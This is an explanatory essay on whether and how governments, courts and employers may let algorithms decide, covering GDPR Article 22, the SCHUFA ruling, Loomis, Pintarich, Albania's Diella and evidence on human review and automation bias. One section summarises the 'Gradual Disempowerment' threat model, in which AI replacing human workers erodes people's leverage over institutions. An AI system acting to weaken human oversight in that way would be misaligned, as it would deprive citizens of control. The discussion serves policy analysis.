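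They argue that legitimate authority has to lead back to a person who is responsible for the decision and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They don't claim that machines would decide badly. In their view, having a second AI system check the first adds a step without supplying such a person. They concede that software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but reply that this improves what the system does without making anyone answerable for it. They therefore rule out transparent machines as well as opaque ones for decisions within the core.

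A parking fine is a good test of the list. Suppose a council's camera records a car in a two-hour bay at noon and again at ten past two, and software finds the owner's address and sends her a demand for £70. If she ignores it for long enough, bailiffs may come to her door. The fine is coercive, so a literal reading of the list would forbid the council to automate it. Yet governments routinely automate penalties like this, and Chesterman gives speed cameras as an example of law clear enough for a machine to apply.

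Restricting "coercive power" to imprisonment and physical force would exclude most of the welfare decisions that Engin and colleagues include among their examples. They could instead say that the fine is only a demand until the owner has had a chance to dispute it before a person, which is a sensible description of many parking schemes. But people could dispute Robodebt's notices too, and that didn't make the scheme acceptable. The camera at least records the fact that makes the owner liable, whereas Robodebt inferred a debt from an average.

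The parking fine is also a problem for how Engin and colleagues answer the objection that people write the rules a machine follows, so its decisions are really human decisions. They reply that nobody could have specified the decisions in the core in advance. That is true of decisions that need contextual moral judgment, but a coercive decision, such as a parking fine, can be easy to specify. Their reply therefore supports only the last item on the list.

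That item does apply to some parking fines. If the driver overstayed because her passenger was having a seizure, somebody should consider whether to excuse her, and Chesterman notes that many places allow a "reasonable excuse" even for speeding. This is a good reason to have a person hear excuses, but not to have one check a thousand tickets that nobody disputes. The other three items are probably more useful as measures of how much care a decision needs. A driver who fails to mention a good excuse loses £70, but an asylum seeker who fails to mention a relevant fact may lose her life, so the state shouldn't rely on her to realise that the fact matters.

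Another question is why the person must be present. Engin and colleagues describe an older form of government in which a minister was responsible for every decision made under her authority, though she can't have seen more than a few of them. If she could answer for decisions she had never seen, we need a further reason why she couldn't answer for a computer's. One possible reason is that an official had seen each case, so Parliament could find out from him what went wrong.

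Engin and colleagues extend the idea to patterns that no single decision reveals. A social media company may remove millions of posts, each for a defensible reason, and gradually narrow what the public can discuss. Engin and colleagues ask for an institution that continuously monitors the whole pattern and can correct it, rather than a person in every such decision. A benefits department needs something similar, because no individual refusal letter would show that its software had begun to refuse lone parents more often than other claimants.

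### Legislatures already delegate

A critic could reply that elected officials handed most decisions to others long ago. Few members of any parliament could check a drug trial, so they leave the approval of medicines to a regulator. Caputo argues that American administrative law has dealt with the problem of delegation for decades. An agency knows more than the legislature that created it and may drift from its purpose, and the same could be true of an AI system. He writes about using AI to govern AI, for example to propose when a company must fully evaluate a new model's risks, but the rules he draws on are more general.

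The constitutional doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle", and Congress must also be explicit when it hands over a question of major importance. Agencies generally have to invite public comments before they make rules. Courts check that an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not a justification it invented later, and judges can do this even when they couldn't assess the science themselves. Caputo would apply similar rules to AI. He suggests that people might still have to design some things, such as critical risk thresholds and rules for autonomous weapons, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI that did so. In other cases, he doesn't rule out a partly opaque system, because a good procedure can make up for some lack of understanding.

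The rule about true reasons is the hardest to transfer, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. Caputo hopes that research into how models work internally will eventually give us better assurance than we have about officials. He doesn't discuss the fact that the head of an agency can lose her job or face a judge's anger, while we know of nothing that works the same way on software. Danaher would add that deference to experts is a compromise we should escape if we can, and that it gets worse as the knowledge gap between experts and everyone else widens.

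Even so, the comparison with agencies suggests that it is better to ask whether elected representatives can set the terms of the delegation, inspect how it is working, and withdraw it than to ask whether a machine made the decision. Secretive officials could fail this test just as software could.

The test is fairly demanding. A minister who tells a supplier to build something accurate hasn't set the terms, because the supplier still has to choose the cut-off. Inspecting the system requires access that the supplier may not want to give, and withdrawing it requires people who can still do the work without it. Engin and colleagues warn that a system built deep into a benefits service can bind future voters, who never agreed to it and can't easily remove it.

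### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister for public procurement and make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had started work that January as a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people find services and obtain documents. The state's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister and gave the software no office of its own.

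Rama said that decisions about tenders would move to Diella step by step. Reuters reported that the government gave no details of any human oversight, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. News reports from the following months describe Diella's work on the website and a recorded speech to parliament, but they don't identify any contract that it awarded by itself. The case is therefore weak evidence about government by machine, because on the public record Diella had worked only as an assistant, despite its title of minister.

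Diella is more informative as an example of delegation. The prime minister could set its terms and withdraw it, but a company that lost a tender would have had no obvious way to inspect how it worked. In December 2025, a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. Suspicion isn't proof, and the investigation didn't concern Diella's decisions. Still, replacing the officials who award contracts does little about corruption if somebody else can quietly change the software's criteria.

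### Would the state still need its citizens?

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them. Citizens influence a government by voting, but the government also depends on workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out policies, and soldiers to obey orders. If enough of them refuse, it has to change course. As AI takes over their work, rulers have less reason to care what people want, and people are less able to force a change by refusing.

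Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence over its own future without any machine rebelling. Replacing each person with a machine might save money or improve a service, and a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. Changes in one area could also speed up changes in another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers lobbied for laws that suited them. This argument counts against accurate and transparent systems as much as opaque ones, since any of them could make people unnecessary. But it rests on consequences, so it would give no reason to keep officials in their jobs if some other safeguard kept governments equally responsive.

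One objection is that a government's need for people to carry out its orders has often been a poor safeguard. Twentieth-century dictatorships needed enormous numbers of clerks and soldiers, and they found them. Under Robodebt, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor warned her superiors that the scheme was producing false debts, but it continued. Still, the argument requires only that refusal sometimes works, and mass refusals by soldiers have helped to bring down several governments.

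People can also have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do rather well in many democracies because so many of them vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes matter only if somebody will remove a government that ignores them, and that those who would have to do this are currently people.

Oil-rich states are probably the closest historical comparison, since a government funded by oil needs its citizens' taxes less. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that states with oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state depends less on taxpayers, although Norway still needed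 Norwegians to staff its courts and army.

The argument is almost no help in judging whether a machine should decide a single benefit claim, because a state that automated every disability decision would still depend on its citizens in many other ways. Automating the police and army would matter far more, because nobody would be left who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

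## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

Lawmakers began reserving decisions for people long before language models existed. France's data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Government offices and companies could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the only basis.

Most later laws follow the weaker rule and restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone. They differ in what triggers the restriction, which may be how much the decision affects someone, whether officials have discretion, or what the decision is about.

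### A right not to have a machine decide

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to companies and public bodies since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so the article covers automated refusals like Ruth Hale's.

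There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests. Public bodies mostly depend on legal authorisation, so a parliament can pass a statute that lets a benefits department automate its decisions. If the decision uses health data, as Hale's does, the department also needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

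Even when an exception applies, she can ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 explicitly grants these rights only for the exceptions based on contracts and consent, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that national laws authorising automation must grant them too. For most benefit claims, Article 22 in effect gives claimants a right to have a person look at the claim after a machine has refused it, which is the kind of right Huq argued against.

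An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce a score and a person sign the decision. The CJEU considered a version of this in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

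According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that banks almost always refused consumers with poor scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score to OQ, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it binds organisations even if nobody complains.

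Under the SCHUFA ruling, the legal status of a score depends on what its users do with it. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues followed the algorithm's recommendation in most cases but not all, and it's hard to say whether a European court would find that they drew strongly on it. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same organisation produces and uses the score. The reasoning seems to fit a department whose officials sign whatever its own software recommends, but the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, so a later court could limit the ruling to scores that one organisation sends to another.

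### Britain's change, and the EU's proposal

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, organisations may generally let a machine make significant decisions alone if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026.

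Britain still bans automated decisions based on health data and other sensitive information, with exceptions. If Hale lived there, the department could refuse her automatically only if she explicitly consented, or if the law required or authorised the decision and it served a substantial public interest. But the Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it, so the ban might give her little extra protection.

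The Act also defines a solely automated decision more fully, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If an official signs two hundred recommended refusals in a morning, that involvement could easily fail the test. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful.

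The police and the intelligence services have their own rules. The police may withhold the safeguards to avoid harming an investigation, for example, but must reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as they reasonably can. The restrictions on automation don't apply to an intelligence service's decision if the process gives somebody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, apparently even if nobody takes that opportunity.

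The EU may loosen its own rule, though probably by less. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions with a conditional permission. Many governments seem to have agreed. In April the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining a compromise text, proposed keeping the prohibition and clarifying the exception for contracts. Under that change, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so a bank with plenty of loan officers could rely on the exception more safely.

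The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February, and that the two sides will then have to negotiate. The existing Article 22 stays in force until they agree on a new text. Relaxing the contract exception would matter much more to banks than to benefits departments, which can rely on statutes.

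### Bans on particular kinds of decision

France has kept its stricter rule for courts. Under article 47 of the amended 1978 act, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour can't rest on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This sentence of the article doesn't include the word "solely", so a French judge who considered a recidivism score along with ten other facts would probably break the rule. The rule doesn't cover court decisions that don't involve assessing anyone's behaviour, such as working out compensation for a broken leg. The justice ministry began developing software called DataJust to help calculate such compensation, but dropped it in 2022.

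French government offices may automate individual decisions if they avoid sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected that an algorithm made the decision, or the decision is void, and they must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm handled that person's case. A person must decide any administrative appeal. In 2018 the Constitutional Council added that an office can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the office's control and approval. An office could meet this condition by fixing a neural network's weights before using it, but the office might still be unable to explain why the network refused a particular claimant.

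In Germany, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have a margin of assessment where courts don't substitute their own view of how a standard applies, as with exam marking.

This test doesn't pick out the cases that need judgment. Whether "with treatment" covers a mother who can't safely take a sedative is a hard question, but a German court would probably treat it as a question of law with one right answer that the court itself could determine. The official would then have no discretion and no margin of assessment, so section 35a would not prevent a machine from deciding. (Benefit claims fall under a separate German statute.) But a rule that lets an official waive a small late fee gives her discretion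 even if she almost always waives it, so section 35a would reserve that decision for a person although it needs hardly any thought.

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers that use software to review treatment requests may not let it deny, delay or change care on the ground that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The ban applies to adverse decisions, so insurers can probably still let software approve requests. A benefits department could likewise use its points table to award claims but not to refuse them. Hale's form, which scored six points, would then have gone to an official. This would save the department less money than full automation, especially if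 it refuses a large share of claims.

A related California law, the No Robo Bosses Act, protects employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law has two tiers, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. No employer, public or private, may rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer who relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also notify the worker in writing and, if asked, describe the data about him.

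The Act doesn't define "primarily", so employers and workers will probably argue about it in court. The duty to corroborate looks easy to satisfy. The reviewer may use personnel files or interview witnesses, but may instead use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a man because he packed too few boxes on Tuesday. A manager who checks the packing data will find that he did, but unless she asks somebody, she won't learn that he spent two hours helping a colleague who had collapsed. A careful manager would call the output incomplete only if she suspected that something was missing.

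The Act covers less than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which would also have applied to hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An employer can therefore still let software reject a job applicant without breaking this law, though in the EU the applicant could rely on Article 22. Another new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

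The EU's AI Act contains a similar ban, which has applied since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts about criminal activity.

### Limits on how much a score may count

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's challenge to his sentencing but limited how much a risk score may count. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced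 Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Under the ruling, a judge may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider them when deciding whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision, but they can't be the determining factor. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. The report must include warnings that, among other things, the company keeps its method secret and some studies have raised questions about whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

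A limit on how much weight a judge gives a score seems hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people often can't tell what influenced them, as the experiment with identical stockings showed. A study of many cases can measure the influence better. In the Dane County trial, also in Wisconsin, the judge agreed with the recommendations of a different kind of score more often when shown them. The score therefore changed the decision for some people, but nobody could tell which ones.

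The requirement of independent support is hard to apply to the length of a sentence. If the other factors fully justify the sentence, the judge doesn't need the score. If they leave her a choice between four years and six, and she chooses six because of the score, she has used it to set the severity, which the court forbade. The rule makes more sense for supervision, where a score might reasonably help a judge decide, for example, how often someone on probation should report to an officer.

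### Duties to oversee

Some rules allow a machine to play a large part but require people to oversee it. The main example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, and many systems used in policing, asylum and the courts. Developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

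Neither article requires an overseer to decide each case, or even to look at it. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second confirmation adds protection only if the second person doesn't copy the first.

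Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026) reported in May that Parliament and the Council had agreed a new timetable, and the change came into force on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the EU's main general protection against automated decisions.

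Canada's Treasury Board issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making for federal departments in 2019. It applies to systems that help officials decide as well as to those that replace them. Before using one, a department fills in a questionnaire about the system's likely effects on people's rights, health and finances, and on the environment. The answers produce a score, which puts the system at one of four levels. At levels I and II, where the effects are moderate at most and likely to be reversible, the system may decide alone. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

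This is a sensible way to use officials' time, but departments rate their own systems. The tool also takes 15 per cent off the score if the department has adopted enough safeguards, such as consulting experts and testing for bias. Level III starts just above 50 per cent of the maximum score, so a system that scores 55 per cent falls to level II with the reduction, and a person no longer has to make the final decision. Testing for bias is worth doing, but it doesn't make the decision less serious for the person it affects. If a person should decide because somebody ought to be answerable to the claimant, as Tasioulas argues, good testing can't replace that person.

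The directive is also an internal government policy, not a statute, and it doesn't bind the provinces. A claimant who thinks a department chose the wrong level can't simply sue for breach of the directive, although the directive might help her argue that the procedure was unfair.

### Does a decision need a mind?

An Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, lost a case because no person had made the decision he was relying on. He owed tax and a large interest charge, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a system, which generated a standard letter stating that the office would accept a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, including interest. Pintarich paid. The office later told him that he still owed interest and that the letter had been a mistake.

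In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office, holding that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, followed by an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had never considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to enforce.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt because complex decisions made without any human mental process were becoming unremarkable. An ordinary person who received such a letter would reasonably believe that the office had made a decision, and he thought it unfair to let the office rely on what had or hadn't gone through an official's mind.

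The idea that only a mind can decide, which defenders of human judgment might welcome, here protected the authority from being bound by its own software. An agency that automates its letters could honour the ones it likes and disown the rest. But if every computer error bound the government, one bad line of code could waive millions in tax. Kerr's approach seems fairer to someone who has already acted on a letter, as Pintarich had.

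A legislature can also easily remove the requirement. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the head of the department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each result as the head's own decision. The mental process in *Pintarich* is therefore required only where Parliament hasn't provided otherwise. Provisions like this give claimants a decision they can appeal against, but the person named as the decision-maker may know nothing about the case and so be responsible in little more than name.

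### Judges and arbitrators

China's courts use AI heavily, but China has one of the plainest rules reserving judicial decisions for people. In December 2022, its Supreme People's Court instructed the country's courts that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI's output as a reference, but they remain responsible for their rulings. The instruction therefore permits software that warns judges when a proposed ruling departs from earlier ones, though judges who get enough of these warnings may stop proposing such rulings.

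In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning. It was reviewing a 2023 case in which a judge had to decide whether an autistic child should be exempt from fees for his treatment, and had included ChatGPT's answers to his questions in the ruling. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot, but it called for judges who use AI to disclose this and check the results. The court's judgment fits the earlier suggestion that the order of deciding and drafting matters more than who writes the draft, although only the judge knows for certain which came first.

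The guidance for judges in England and Wales, as revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for everything produced in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal analysis. But it doesn't generally require them to tell the parties how they prepared a judgment, so a litigant might never find out that a judge ignored the advice.

Two American cases suggest that rules for judges also need to cover their staff. In 2025 federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later said that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to help draft them. California has also banned lawyers from handing core work wholly to AI, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

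Reports that a country already has a robot judge deserve some suspicion. News stories from 2019 onward described an Estonian project to have AI decide small claims, but in 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing any such system.

Private arbitration has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. It analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator must review and approve. A start-up called Arbitrus has offered arbitration with no human arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't expressly require arbitrators to be human, but France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to serve. Guidelines issued in 2024 by the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their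 personal mandate to AI, though they bind only those who adopt them.

Consent may justify treating arbitration differently when the parties have a real choice. If two building firms choose a cheap, quick AI arbitrator, the loser has little to complain about. Hale has no such choice, because only one department pays the benefit. But many people agree to arbitration by accepting the standard terms of a job or a phone contract, and their consent to an AI arbitrator would mean very little.

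### Choosing a trigger

A legislature that wants to reserve some decisions for people has to tell officials which ones. The triggers in these laws lead to quite different results for a parking fine, Hale's refusal and a prison sentence.

| Trigger | £70 parking fine | Hale's refusal | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person | Yes, because a fine has legal effects | Yes | Yes |
| Discretion | No, if the law fixes the amount | Probably not | Usually |
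| Subject matter | Only if the legislature lists it | Only if the legislature lists it | Yes under France's rule, if it assesses behaviour |

A rule triggered by a decision's effects covers almost everything a government does to people, including issuing parking fines. The law then needs exceptions, and these largely determine which decisions are reserved for people. Canada avoids this by grading the effects, but it grades whole systems rather than individual decisions. The same system may decide the claims of one person who would be annoyed to lose fifty dollars a week and another who would be evicted.

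Lists of subjects are the easiest to apply, since an insurer knows when it is refusing treatment. But what they include depends on who has persuaded the legislature. California's unions supported the law on dismissals. People who claim disability benefits are much less organised, so a list that grows in response to campaigns may leave them out.

None of these laws directly makes human involvement depend on whether the existing rules settle the case, although judgment is needed when they don't. Such a law would be hard to write, because often nobody knows that the rules don't settle a case until somebody has looked at it. German tax law partly solves this problem. A tax office may issue a fully automated assessment only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and the form must include a space where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should consider. Writing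 in that space takes the return out of the fully automated process.

The German statute on benefit procedures similarly requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts a claimant has supplied, even if the automated process would not have picked them up. Under that rule, the department would have had to consider her son's seizures if Hale had thought to mention them.

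## Does human review of algorithmic decisions work?

Human review means a person must approve an algorithm's output, or at least be able to change it. Many of the laws that restrict automation let an authority use an algorithm on the assumption that a human reviewer will notice and correct its mistakes.

Suppose the department handling Ruth Hale's case uses software to draft each refusal and has an official sign it, and Hale has attached a letter about her son's seizures. To correct the refusal, the official must open the letter, see why it matters, and make the effort to change the result. Say the official opens such letters half the time, sees the point of 60 per cent of those opened, and acts on 80 per cent of those. Although none of these rates looks especially low, the official then corrects only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, of the mistakes that a letter could have revealed.

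She may not have time to do even that well. An official with 300 files in a seven-hour day has

7 × 60 × 60 / 300 = 84 seconds

for each, if she never takes a break. A 700-word letter takes most people nearly three minutes to read. She could give ten difficult claims twenty minutes apiece, which would leave about 45 seconds for each of the other 290, but she would first have to know which ten were difficult.

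More time wouldn't help if the file contained only the form, since she could only check that six is less than eight. She needs information that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to use it, and the authority to change the result. She also needs to know that disagreeing won't count against her. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, which the Council of Europe published in 2018, warned that officials may "rubber stamp" a machine's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise, or because they want to reduce their own responsibility.

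### What the rules ask of reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

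An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. Many of these laws also let people request human review afterwards, but that puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know she can ask.

Giving officials real discretion isn't enough, because they often use it badly. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or to follow its recommendation despite contrary evidence. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

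The policies that call for "meaningful" review don't define it, but Green finds that they generally expect reviewers to be free to disagree with the algorithm, to understand it, and to weigh everything relevant. Most judges are already free to disagree. Explanations of an algorithm's output haven't reliably helped people use it, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. Weighing everything relevant is hard because a score changes what people pay attention to. In simulated sentencing and bail decisions, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it.

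Reviewers both defer too much and override too much when they can't tell good advice from bad. One reason they can't is that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983.

Green's case is strong, but one study complicates it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Unlike an official with only Hale's form, they could consult the report itself and the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a score without knowing about the fault.

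### When are two better than one?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare results across such different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

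People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but they generally did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. A negative number in this table means the combination did worse than the better of those two.

| | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
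| Tasks of creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Deciding whether to pay a benefit belongs in the second row, and writing the letter that explains the decision belongs in the third. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as the one in the last row.

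Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, in which an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time. People alone got 55 per cent of the hotel reviews right, and people with the AI got 69 per cent, so they made the AI's results worse. With the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to ignore it.

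This weakens the case for review as a check on accurate machines, since people add the most where the machine is weakest. But whether review works also depends on the alternative. If the law forbids full automation, the department must compare officials who use the software with officials who don't. In the experiments where AI was better alone, using it improved people's results by 0.74.

The experiments can't rule out better ways of combining people and AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the machine in advance. Their results were encouraging, but three experiments are too few to establish anything.

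Nearly all of this research also predates the wide use of language models, though the results of later studies with them look similar. In "From Tool to Teammate" (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues gave diagnostic problems to 70 clinicians. Those with ordinary reference tools averaged 75 per cent. Those who worked with a customised GPT model averaged 85 per cent if they saw its output before giving their own opinion, and 82 per cent if they saw it afterwards. The model alone scored 90 per cent, though its lead over the clinicians who used it wasn't statistically significant.

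An average like that can hide what happens when the model is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found in "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (2026) that bad advice can be worse than none. People solving reasoning puzzles did 25 percentage points better with a chatbot than without one when it was right, and 15 points worse when the researchers had made it wrong. Puzzles differ greatly from benefit claims, but a fluent paragraph explaining why Hale doesn't qualify could mislead an official in the same way.

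### Which advice do officials follow?

Experiments on public decisions suggest that blind trust in machines isn't the main danger. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told that it came from a human expert. Both groups may still have deferred too much, so the result doesn't show that people gave the algorithm the right amount of trust.

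The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The pattern didn't appear when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, we don't know how long the scandal's effect lasts.

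*'Just like I thought'* tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of predictive policing software. They tended to follow its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers would catch some of the software's errors, but they would also discard good advice that contradicted a prejudice, which is when a fair algorithm could have helped.

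This makes review unpredictable for the person affected. An official who thinks that parents exaggerate will find Hale's refusal plausible and sign it. If she has a sick child, she may stop and read the letter. Over a thousand claims, the department might record a respectable number of overrides, but the remaining errors would be concentrated among the people its officials were least inclined to believe.

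### Who takes the blame?

Human review can also change who is blamed for a mistake. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person supervising an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest operator, even if she had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built or chose it.

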